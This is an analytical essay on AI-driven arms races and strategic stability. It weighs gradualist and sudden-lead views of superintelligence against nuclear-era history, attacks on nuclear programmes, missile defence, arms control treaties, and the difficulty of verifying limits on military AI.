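In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (February 2026), the RAND researcher Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, through many small steps and at different times in different fields. He argues that biology, scientific discovery and strategic decision-making involve so many interacting causes and so much chance that more intelligence may not yield proportionate gains. Where AI does help, people will often need years to validate a discovery or manufacture a product. There would then be no single moment when one state could disarm the others. Mazarr bases a strategy of restraint and resilience on this expectation of a gradual transition.

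Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think a sudden lead is plausible, so they want states to deter bids for dominance by threatening sabotage. They accept that the United States and China are probably only months apart, but argue that a state that achieved intelligence recursion could expand its research effort enough to leave the other far behind. They say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They worry less about any particular weapon than about one state being able to develop and field new ones faster than everyone else.

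The present acceleration is well short of what Hendrycks and Khoja's argument requires. If a leader starts six months ahead and works at 1.7 times the historical pace while its rival stays at the historical pace, the gap after a year is about 14 months of ordinary progress. Hendrycks and Khoja quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year. At that speed, the same six-month lead would grow to nine and a half years.

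Both calculations assume that the rival neither speeds up nor copies the leader. That is doubtful, since rivals also use AI for research, and Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman researcher and perhaps the model itself. Theft would narrow the gap, but it might also start recursive self-improvement in a second country.

It is also not certain that recursion would run so fast. Some improvements in training methods help only in very large training runs. Some apparent software progress may therefore have depended on growing computing power, and would slow down if the number of AI researchers grew without more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this objection but thinks the effect is small, based on a guess about how companies measure their progress. He has asked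 them to publish the data that would settle the question.

Industrial delays support Mazarr's argument more strongly, but mainly when a capability requires building something. The table uses invented figures, in months, and assumes that AI makes research and design ten times as fast but doesn't change how long fielding takes.

| Capability | Research | Design | Fielding | Total now | Total with AI |
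|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large missile defence | 6 | 24 | 96 | 126 | 99 |
| A new way to analyse existing signals | 6 | 6 | 2 | 14 | about 3 |

The missile defence would still take more than eight years, because AI has sped up only the shorter stages. The total for signal analysis drops by more than three-quarters. New factories need construction workers, machines and electricity before they make anything, even if superintelligence speeds factories up as well, as Hendrycks and Khoja could reply, and AI makes military hardware much cheaper, as Pimpale expects. Even a data centre can't run until its chips arrive. Cottier and Bye assumed four months between Huawei's sale of a chip and its use when they estimated Horinger's capacity.

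Organisations also add delays. An AI that finishes its research in a week can do little to speed up a ministry's annual budget. These delays matter even for software, as the slow repair of the Glasswing flaws suggests, and they slow the defender as well as the attacker. A threatened state that needs new submarines faces the longest fielding lag. If its rival's advantage lies in software, industrial delay hurts the threatened state, which is the one Mazarr wants to reassure.

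Mazarr's argument therefore seems right for missile defences, sensor networks and anything else that a disarming strike needs in large numbers. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is stronger for tools that find launchers in existing data or interfere with communications. Such tools would not disarm a major nuclear power by themselves, but they could change the odds of a successful disarming strike within months. That is faster than most diplomacy, and in the bargaining models, shifts that fast are dangerous.

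Mazarr concedes that perceptions matter at least as much as the facts. He reports that Chinese experts mostly see a long contest over putting AI to use rather than an approaching moment of defeat, and he expects leaders on all sides to recognise gradual change. That expectation may be optimistic, since analysts who had OpenAI's 13 data points still disagreed about whether progress had accelerated, caught up after a delay or been mismeasured. A government watching a secret project in another country would have much less evidence.

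## Historical cases of states facing a rival's new weapon

In the late 1940s, American analysts knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build an atomic bomb and that success would end the monopoly the United States had held since 1945, but Soviet secrecy hid nearly everything else. American leaders had to decide whether to exploit the monopoly without knowing how long it would last.

### The American atomic monopoly

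Declassified documents collected by Burr (2009) show how wrong the forecasts of the first Soviet atomic test were. In 1948 and 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) considered mid-1953 the most probable date, though it allowed that mid-1950 was possible. The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949. On 9 September the CIA's director sent President Truman a report, later reprinted by *Foreign Policy*, about abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific. On 20 September the agency's analysts produced another paper that again gave mid-1953.

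The office that wrote the estimates overlooked a good deal of useful evidence that CIA agents had gathered about the production in eastern Germany of a metal needed for processing uranium. American intelligence also did not know how much Soviet spies had taken from the wartime bomb project. Burr thinks this spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

The Air Force detected the test anyway, because in 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, had ordered a system for detecting foreign nuclear explosions. By the spring of 1949, aircraft were routinely carrying air filters over the North Pacific. On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive particles. This was the system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. More flights, rainwater samples and separate analyses by American and British scientists confirmed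 the finding, and Truman announced it on 23 September. A missile warning system with that many false alarms would be very dangerous, but in this case scientists had almost three weeks to check the alert, and nobody had to launch anything in the meantime.

The commitment problem gave the United States a reason to attack the Soviet Union before the American nuclear monopoly ended. The historian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war was widespread and influenced postwar planning. Leaders tended to express it cryptically, because striking first offended an American ideal. The political scientist George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) examines why the United States didn't use its advantage to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb.

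One reason the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before it had an atomic bomb is that an attack might not have worked. According to the historian David Holloway, a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The United States had only about fifty bombs in mid-1948, all unassembled, and the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe in reply. The mistaken forecast that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb until 1953 may also have helped to keep the peace. Leaders in 1948 were under less pressure to decide whether to attack than they would have been if they had known they had only one year.

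The historian Marc Trachtenberg showed in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1989) that talk of preventive war increased after the United States lost its nuclear monopoly. In August 1950 the Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed starting a war to compel peace, and the government disowned the speech. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered privately whether the United States had a duty to fight while the odds were good, but his administration formally rejected preventive war the next year.

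The advocates still saw an opportunity because the Soviet Union had tested one bomb but did not yet have an arsenal. According to Burr, it could have delivered only a few bombs at the end of 1951, and large-scale production began in 1953. So the first test came almost four years before the date analysts had considered most probable, but a sizeable arsenal came only at about that date. The Air Force, which had underestimated the threat just weeks earlier, overestimated it in October 1949, when it credited the Soviet Union with already being able to bomb the north-western United States.

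The Soviet test had political effects before the Soviet Union had an arsenal. It was one of the reasons for NSC 68, a U.S. government report of April 1950 that called for a huge increase in military spending. The Soviet leadership had kept its bomb project secret to avoid provoking such an increase. Burr also thinks the bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South that June, though Stalin had other reasons for confidence, including the Communist victory in China.

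### China's bomb

In the early 1960s the United States faced a similar choice over China, this time with intelligence from satellites and spy planes. President Kennedy was deeply worried, and Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that he seriously considered force. The options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow find out whether the Soviet Union might help stop China, but Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest.

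Others in the government doubted that a Chinese bomb would change much. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a small and vulnerable arsenal would make Chinese leaders cautious and that an attack would probably only delay their nuclear programme. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. China exploded its first device on 16 October. American analysts had expected the device to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so they had misjudged which part of the programme was furthest ahead. An attack based on their understanding might have done less damage than its planners hoped.

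After getting the bomb, China was less reckless than Kennedy had feared, and within five years it had to fear a preventive attack. Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border in March 1969, and that August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union struck China's nuclear facilities. Historians still disagree about whether Moscow was planning an attack or trying to frighten China into negotiating.

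Beijing took the threat seriously enough to move leaders out of the capital and place its forces on high alert in October, and people across the country dug shelters. China had only a small arsenal and few ways to reach Soviet cities, but Soviet planners could not be sure of destroying every weapon, and they would also have had to fight a huge conventional war if they attacked. Border talks began that month. China's quick measures probably made a disarming strike harder, but putting an inexperienced nuclear force on alert during a crisis also made an accident more likely.

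### How often states attack nuclear programmes

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Using statistical models, they identified three factors that made this more likely: earlier violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the state seeking the bomb, and divergent foreign policies.

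The coefficient for earlier violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.9 to 4.8. These figures are in the model's units and are not multiples of risk. Earlier violent conflict very probably matters, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code in 2020 and got the same result. This confirms the calculation but does not test the choices about which episodes count as serious consideration.

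States have rarely attacked a rival's nuclear program. In Fuhrmann's survey, they have targeted the nuclear facilities or materials of non-nuclear states more than a dozen times since 1941, beginning with a failed British commando raid on a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway. Most attacks took place during wars already under way. Iran targeted Iraq in 1980, Israel did so in 1981, and the United States did so in 1991, 1993 and 1998, so the cases are not all independent of one another. Every non-nuclear state attacked was undemocratic, although several democracies also built or considered building nuclear weapons.

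Fuhrmann and Kreps find that fear of retaliation or international condemnation does not stop attackers, and that states will accept serious consequences if they feel sufficiently threatened. But Fuhrmann's survey describes leaders who held back because of the consequences. American officials thought the military consequences of attacking China and North Korea would be too severe. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant, but India called it off at the last minute. Indian officials worried about condemnation abroad.

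The two findings may be compatible. A threatened government draws up plans to attack, then decides whether to carry them out based on what it expects to lose. A dataset that counts serious consideration of an attack as well as actual attacks will capture the decision to plan better than the decision to attack.

In another cross-national study, Sobek, Foster and Robison found that the risk of armed conflict rises as a state gets closer to acquiring nuclear weapons. Much as Powell would, they argue that the coming change in bargaining power gives rivals a reason to settle old disputes by force before the state has the weapons. They also stress that the change is slow enough to give rivals the opportunity to do so. A much faster weapons programme would leave rivals less time to plan an attack, but also less time to find an alternative.

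None of these cases involved removing an existing nuclear deterrent. Some Americans wanted to strike the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Libya hoped to hit Israel's main nuclear plant after 1981, but neither attack happened. Iraq did fire missiles at the Israeli plant in 1991, but none came close to hitting it.

### Israel's strikes and the wars with Iran

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor that France had supplied for peaceful purposes and that international inspectors were monitoring. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, feared that Iraq would otherwise build several nuclear bombs and use them to carry out another Holocaust. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

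The longer-term effect of Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is less clear. Using Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the raid and started a secret one because of it. Fuhrmann notes that American bombers missed some Iraqi nuclear facilities in the 1991 Gulf War because the United States did not know where they were or even that they existed. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, the raid reduced a known risk but led Iraq to create one that was harder to detect.

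The attack on Syria in September 2007 seems to have worked better. Israel bombed a reactor at al Kibar, built with North Korean help, before it started running. Syria bulldozed the remains and is not known to have tried again. President George W. Bush had refused to order a U.S. strike because he thought bombing a country without warning or a public justification would cause "severe blowback", but few leaders condemned Israel. Fuhrmann points out that Iraq and Syria each depended on a single main facility and that neither was about to finish a bomb.

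Iran had many nuclear facilities, some of them deep underground. Israel and the United States bombed them in a twelve-day war in June 2025 and attacked Iran again from 28 February 2026. *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program*, a Reuters story in the *Miami Herald* in May 2026, reported that before June 2025 American agencies believed Iran could build a bomb in three to six months if it decided to. The first attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and the agencies raised their estimate to between nine months and a year. Two months of renewed war did not change that estimate, partly because the United States was now aiming mostly at conventional forces.

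So the strikes added about six months to the time Iran would need, but they also left the outside world knowing much less about the programme. The Associated Press, in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), reported in November that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had still been unable to inspect any of the bombed sites. When inspectors last checked, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. Nobody outside Iran can confirm where it is. The agency also does not know the location of another enrichment plant, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. According to Reuters, in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026), inspectors were due to visit the plant the next day, when the bombing began.

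This loss matters because inspections provide warning. The IAEA's guidelines call for checking such material every month. If inspectors had noticed a diversion within a month, and a bomb took three to six months to build, other governments would have had two to five months to respond. By November 2026 inspectors had been away for seventeen months, longer than the highest estimate of the time Iran would need. A longer build time offers less protection if nobody can tell when the state has started. Spies and satellites can still reveal a good deal, and there is no public evidence that Iran has begun to build a bomb.

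Supporters of the strikes can point to gains the estimate may leave out. In the same Reuters story, the former inspector David Albright says Israel's killing of leading scientists has made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. Some American officials add that Iran's weakened air defences would make it easier to stop a later rush for the bomb. In *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities*, Bunn (2026) accepts that the attacks set the programme back but thinks they have left a harder-line government more determined to build a deterrent.

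The consequences were also much more severe than in 1981 or 2007. The February attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, and Iran choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. A truce in April and a framework agreement in June did not end the fighting. In late August, *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains* (Ben Ari, 2026) described continuing disruption in the strait and shrinking American stocks of weapons. By September, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran's Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump's military options* (2026), the Pentagon was hurrying to test munitions that might penetrate deeper than the ones it had used in 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and could barely defend its airspace, so an attack on a nuclear power would presumably be far harder.

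### Sputnik and the missile gap

Most states that face a new weapon don't attack. They adapt, and the time this takes has varied enormously.

| What alarmed the rival | Response | Time until it entered service |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet test of a long-range missile, August 1957 | Polaris submarines, November 1960 | about 3 years |
| The same test | Minuteman missiles in silos, October 1962 | about 5 years |
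| US notice that it would leave the ABM Treaty, December 2001 | Avangard, a manoeuvring glide vehicle, December 2019 | 18 years |
| The same notice | Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo, still in testing in October 2025 | at least 24 years |

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 on a version of the missile it had tested in August. Americans could now see that Soviet rockets might reach them in about half an hour. They did not know how many missiles the Soviet Union was building, and Khrushchev exaggerated the number. In 1958 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range missiles within three or four years. A "missile gap" of that size would have threatened the American bombers on their airfields, the problem Wohlstetter's team had studied.

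The missile gap did not exist. After American satellites began to photograph Soviet territory in August 1960, analysts drastically cut their estimates of Soviet launchers, and even their September 1961 estimate of 10 to 25 was probably too high. Correcting the mistake took about four years and depended on a new means of observation.

By then the United States had already changed its forces. It could move quickly because engineers had begun work on Polaris before Sputnik, and the Navy brought the first patrol forward by several years. Submarines and silos made the American deterrent safer whether or not the gap existed, so they were worth building despite the uncertainty. The quicker measures were riskier. In October 1960, a new warning radar in Greenland registered the rising moon as a missile attack. The Air Force also kept some bombers in the air with hydrogen bombs aboard to protect the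 planes from a surprise attack. In January 1961 one broke up over North Carolina and dropped two bombs, neither of which produced a nuclear explosion.

The response also frightened the Soviet Union, which was now far behind. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to catch up cheaply. During the crisis that followed, the Air Force rushed its first Minuteman missiles onto alert and bypassed some normal safeguards against an unauthorised launch, as the political scientist Scott Sagan later documented.

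### Missile defence and the responses to it

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to find out whether the United States could stop a massive missile attack, perhaps with weapons in space. Soviet leaders knew the technology did not exist, but they feared that it might one day be good enough to stop a Soviet retaliation weakened by an American first strike, and that the research would produce other weapons.

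Soviet scientists under the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov quickly concluded that a large defence in space would be vulnerable and that countermeasures would cost much less than the defence itself. They had in effect applied the test of cost-effectiveness that Nitze set out two years later. The military industry still won approval in 1985 for large programmes of its own. Pavel Podvig, who studied Soviet documents from the period, found that many of these programmes were made up of projects that designers had already wanted to build. One programme launched a test model for an orbital laser station in May 1987, but it failed to reach orbit.

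The main damage in those years was diplomatic. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on very deep cuts in nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over whether to confine the American missile defence research to laboratories. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped limits on missile defence as a condition for an agreement on medium-range missiles. The United States never built Reagan's shield, and the Clinton administration ended the programme in 1993.

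In 1987 Soviet designers responded to the US Strategic Defense Initiative by starting work on a glide vehicle that could manoeuvre around missile defences. The project outlasted both the Initiative and the Soviet Union, and eventually led to Avangard, which entered service in 2019. A state's response to a new weapon can therefore arrive long after the original threat has disappeared, and then become a new problem for its rival.

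In June 2002, the United States left the ABM Treaty, which had limited missile defences since 1972. President Putin presented Russia's answer in March 2018. Besides Avangard and Poseidon, it included Burevestnik, a very long-range, nuclear-powered cruise missile. Putin said the United States had refused to listen to Russia's objections and should listen now.

The American defence posed no immediate danger, since it could engage only about eleven warheads and Russia had well over a thousand deployed. Russian planners worried about what the defence might become, especially in combination with a first strike. Status and the interests of Russian weapons designers probably also played a part. Because Russia's existing missiles could already overwhelm the defence, its government could take decades to respond. The long delays in the table therefore reflect limited urgency as well as the pace of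 Russian industry.

Poseidon is fairly stabilising in one respect. It would take many hours to cross an ocean, so it is poorly suited to a surprise attack but could still be used to retaliate after one. Poseidon and Burevestnik have created other dangers, however. An explosion at a test site in August 2019, which American officials linked to Burevestnik, killed at least five people and released radiation. Both weapons would also travel for hours with a nuclear reactor and a nuclear warhead but no crew.

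The same cycle may now be repeating. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new national missile defence, later named Golden Dome, which would include interceptors in orbit. In May he said it would cost $175 billion and be ready in about three years. The same month, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the orbital interceptors alone might cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over twenty years. The government had published few technical details, so rivals had to react mainly to the program's stated goals.

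Russia and China called the US Golden Dome missile defence plan "deeply destabilizing" in a joint statement in May 2025. China urged the United States to drop it, and North Korea described it as preparation for nuclear war in space. China has more reason to worry than Russia because its arsenal is smaller, and a defence that Russia could overwhelm might stop most of the missiles China had left after a US first strike. In October 2025 Russia announced tests of Burevestnik and Poseidon. Both projects are much older than Golden Dome, but the plan gives Russia another argument for finishing them.

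A missile defence in orbit also gives rivals a reason to attack satellites. In 2024 American officials accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use in space, which Russia denied. A single nuclear explosion there could disable many satellites, including those that warn of a missile attack. A rival that prepared to defeat Golden Dome with such a weapon would therefore make crises more dangerous for both sides. States can begin these preparations as soon as a defence programme looks serious, years before anyone knows whether the defence will work.

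### How much these cases can tell

Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, warns that policymakers want lessons from nuclear history, whereas good historians stress uncertainty, context and events that do not generalise. This warning applies strongly here because there have been only a few episodes in which one nuclear power feared that another was about to make it defenceless, and most involved the same two countries.

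The known cases are also a biased sample. If Debs and Monteiro are right, the threat of preventive war works best when it keeps a state from ever starting a weapons programme, and such decisions leave little trace. Governments also keep abandoned plans secret, sometimes for decades, so Fuhrmann and Kreps could count only the cases that had become public.

Luck is even harder to measure. The bombs over North Carolina did not explode, and the officers who received the false alarm from Greenland doubted it, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time. If ten such episodes had each carried a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, the chance of getting through them all would have been about 60 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent if the risk had been 1 per cent. Since a peaceful outcome was likely in either case, historians cannot use it to determine which risk is closer to the truth.

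The Soviet Union in 1961 probably came closer than any other major nuclear power to losing its deterrent. During that year's Berlin crisis, the White House adviser Carl Kaysen outlined a limited first strike against the few Soviet weapons that could reach the United States. Kaysen thought the strike had a fair chance of success but that any missiles it missed might kill millions of Americans. Kennedy did not order it. The Soviet Union could still have retaliated with some long-range weapons and devastated Western Europe with shorter-range ones. By the late 1960s, Soviet silos and submarines had made such a plan hopeless. No major nuclear power has lost its deterrent, so nobody has seen how such a state or its rival would behave.

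## The record of arms control under changing technology

Rivals can also agree to limit a weapon before it gives either of them a decisive lead. The agreement must define what it limits, and a later invention may fall outside that definition. Drafters have handled this in different ways.

| Treaty | What it limited | Treatment of new inventions |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | Missile launchers | Allowed unless they added launchers |
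| ABM Treaty (1972–2002) | Missile defences | No deployment until both sides agreed on limits |
| Biological Weapons Convention (since 1975) | Germs and toxins with no peaceful justification | Covered from the start |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (since 1997) | Toxic chemicals meant for prohibited purposes | Covered from the start, but routine inspections follow lists |
| New START (2011–26) | Deployed missiles, bombers and warheads | Either side could raise the matter |

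### Counting launchers

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union began in November 1969. In May 1972 they produced the ABM Treaty and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, together known as SALT I. The Interim Agreement froze the number of silos and capped the number of launch tubes on submarines. Each side could count both by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors. But the agreement did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry, so it left MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile attack several targets, unrestricted.

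The SALT I negotiators knew about MIRVs, which the United States first tested in 1968 and began putting in silos in June 1970, while the talks were under way. Each government proposed a ban that suited itself. The American version required on-site inspection, which Moscow would not accept, and the Soviet version allowed testing, so that Soviet engineers could catch up. SALT I failed to stop MIRVs because neither side was ready to give them up. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the American side, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs.

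A simplified example shows what limiting launchers but not warheads allowed. Two states have 1,000 missiles each, all in silos, and each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything leaves its victim with about 200 missiles and itself with none. With three warheads per missile, the attacker can aim two at every silo with 667 missiles. About 40 of the victim's missiles survive, and the attacker still has 333. Both states have kept to the launcher limit throughout, but striking first now looks much more attractive. In reality, submarines at sea kept the balance from becoming this bad.

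Under SALT II, signed in 1979, if a state had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had already deployed MIRVs in large numbers. The United States never ratified the treaty, though both sides mostly kept to its limits until 1986.

### "Other physical principles"

The ABM Treaty included provisions for technology that did not yet exist. The missile defences of 1972 consisted of interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars, but scientists were already thinking about lasers. Article V prohibited the development, testing or deployment of any defence based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Agreed Statement D, which accompanied the treaty, dealt with future systems that used "other physical principles". If either side created one, the two governments would discuss specific limits,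 and neither could deploy it until they had adopted those limits by amending the treaty.

The SALT I Interim Agreement allowed each side to deploy any weapon it did not limit, but Agreed Statement D of the ABM Treaty required a side with a new kind of missile defense to get its rival's consent before deploying it.

The Reagan administration reinterpreted the wording when it wanted to test new kinds of missile defence in space. In October 1985 the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed such tests. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the bans in Article V covered only interceptors, launchers and radars, because Article II describes a missile defence system as "currently consisting of" those technologies. Statement D would then be the only rule for new technologies, and it restricts only their deployment.

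On the traditional reading, the word "currently" only introduced examples of 1972 technology, so Article V covered space-based defences of every kind. Statement D, on this reading, dealt only with new technology at the few fixed land sites where the treaty allowed defences. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, supported this reading. So did Senator Sam Nunn, who reviewed the record in 1987 and found that the Senate had approved the treaty on that understanding.

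The Reagan administration insisted that Sofaer's interpretation was justified but said it would keep its tests within the traditional one. Congress then used the defence budget to hold it to this, and the Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional reading in 1993. The clause continued to limit US testing for those eight years, even though the government had found a legal argument for avoiding it. The lasers were far from ready, which made compliance easier than it would have been with a finished weapon. The United States left the treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice, as the text allowed.

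### Banning a purpose

Treaty drafters can prohibit uses of a technology instead of naming the technology itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical, or ingredient for making one, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. Chlorine is therefore legal for treating water but not for use in a bomb, and the ban already covers the use of nerve agents that have not yet been invented as weapons.

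Inspectors can't check intentions at every chemical plant, so routine verification under the Chemical Weapons Convention relies on three lists, or schedules, of particular chemicals. The Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists developed in secret from the 1970s, were not on these lists when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. The attack still violated the convention, which had prohibited the use of such agents as weapons since it took effect in 1997. In November 2019, its members added these agents to the strictest schedule.

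The Chemical Weapons Convention's main achievement is that its members destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemicals, under inspection. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. The convention has been less effective against undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 but kept part of its programme hidden and went on using chemical weapons, including chlorine.

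The Biological Weapons Convention uses a similar definition but has almost no way to check compliance. It covers biological agents and toxins, whatever their origin, of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Governments signed it in 1972, a year before scientists first moved a gene from one organism into another and grew copies of it, and the text covered engineered germs without needing an amendment.

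The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. From the mid-1970s, an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom worked on making bacteria resistant to antibiotics. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the government blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, one of Biopreparat's leaders, later said he had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme and corrected that belief.

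The treaty wording that best covered new technology also made compliance hardest to verify. An inspector who finds a fermenter full of bacteria has to determine what it is for, while an analyst can count missile silos from a photograph.

### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its drafters expected new weapons, so Article V allowed either state to raise the matter in the treaty's consultative commission if it believed "a new kind of strategic offensive arm" was emerging. The other state had to discuss the weapon but could deploy it in the meantime.

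New START worked well for new weapons that resembled old ones. Avangard, Russia's glide vehicle, flies on a long-range ballistic missile, which the treaty already counted. Russia showed it to American inspectors in November 2019. Poseidon and Burevestnik are neither ballistic missiles nor bombers, and Russia maintained that the treaty did not cover them. The United States had protected its own options similarly. When the Senate approved the treaty in 2010, it recorded its view that future long-range weapons without nuclear warheads would not count as a new kind of arm under the treaty.

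Discussion also requires both governments to be willing to meet. Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and in February 2023 Russia suspended its participation over the war in Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Perry World House attributes this mainly to the war and to American worries that a force sized for Russia alone would be too small as China builds up. The exotic weapons were a minor factor. A clause about new technology can't preserve a treaty when political relations between the signatories fail, or when a third country's forces start to matter as much as theirs.

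### Enough inspection, but not too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue that states often pay for an arms race, even when they could agree to hold the same balance for less, because inspection can endanger them. Inspection must reveal enough to assure each side that the other is complying, but what it reveals may also help a rival attack. If assurance requires a state to reveal more than it safely can, there is no deal.

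Suppose, hypothetically, that a state gains 2 by cheating if inspectors miss it and loses 3 if they catch it. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of getting caught exceeds 40 per cent. But inspections also reveal the location of the state's weapons to its rival. If the rival's chance of a successful disarming strike is 1 per cent without inspections and rises by one percentage point for every ten-point increase in the detection rate, a state that won't accept a chance above 7 per cent can allow inspections that catch up to 60 per cent of violations. Both sides can therefore accept inspections that catch between 40 and 60 per cent of violations.

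A technological surprise can close this gap by raising the detection rate needed to deter cheating or by lowering the rate the state can tolerate. If a new weapon raises the gain from cheating from 2 to 6, inspectors have to catch violations more than 67 per cent of the time, which the state considers too dangerous to allow. If better analysis makes every inspection report twice as useful to an attacker, the state can tolerate a detection rate of only 30 per cent, which is too low to deter cheating. No deal is possible in either case. Advanced AI might both increase the gain from cheating and make inspection reports more useful to attackers.

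Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in the great powers' arms races between the world wars, the Cold War, and the rivalry with Iraq after 1991. They calculate that these rivalries account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. In 1960, inspectors in the Soviet Union would have seen how few long-range missiles it had and where they stood. Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons by the mid-1990s but went on obstructing inspectors, even though this did it great harm. Its fear of spying was reasonable, as American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

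The same problem helped defeat an attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft that had taken more than six years to negotiate, arguing that its inspections would miss cheats and would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the first objection concerns assurance and the second concerns security.

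SALT I escaped the trade-off because it counted silos, which each side's satellites had already photographed, so confirming their number gave little away. Later treaties relied on measurements that revealed one thing and hid the rest. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the solution, a neutron detector that let inspectors identify the missile from its warheads' emissions without seeing how the warheads were built.

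Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no measurable equivalent of a neutron count, which experts could check against an agreed standard. No instrument shows what an AI model can do or what its owner wants it for, and methods for reading a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to convince every expert, let alone a rival government.

### AI in the "dead zone"

In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that AI fits the older treaties badly because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and because it is deeply integrated into the rest of a country's economy and armed forces. Nuclear technology is fairly easy on both counts, since an enrichment plant is a large, unusual building that inspectors can visit without seeing much else. The same AI model, however, may serve a hospital and a missile unit, often with nothing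 in the model to distinguish the two uses. To be sure that no forbidden work was going on, inspectors would have to look almost everywhere, including at commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of difficulties a "dead zone" for arms control.

The dead zone is the most difficult case of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because detecting violations requires the most access where access reveals the most. It also explains why banning particular uses of AI would not be enough. A one-sentence ban on using AI to disarm a nuclear power could cover every future model, but nobody could verify compliance, because finding missile launchers in satellite images takes much the same software as finding fishing boats.

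Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose making AI's military uses visible rather than limiting AI itself. A cartel of the leading AI states and companies would set common standards, such as verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or special safety protocols for military systems. Firms would have commercial reasons to join, because members could charge governments more and get public help with compliance costs, while outsiders might lose access to rich markets. In 2015, Vaynman and Coe had argued that the nuclear non-proliferation regime works as a cartel of this kind, in which the superpowers colluded to keep others out.

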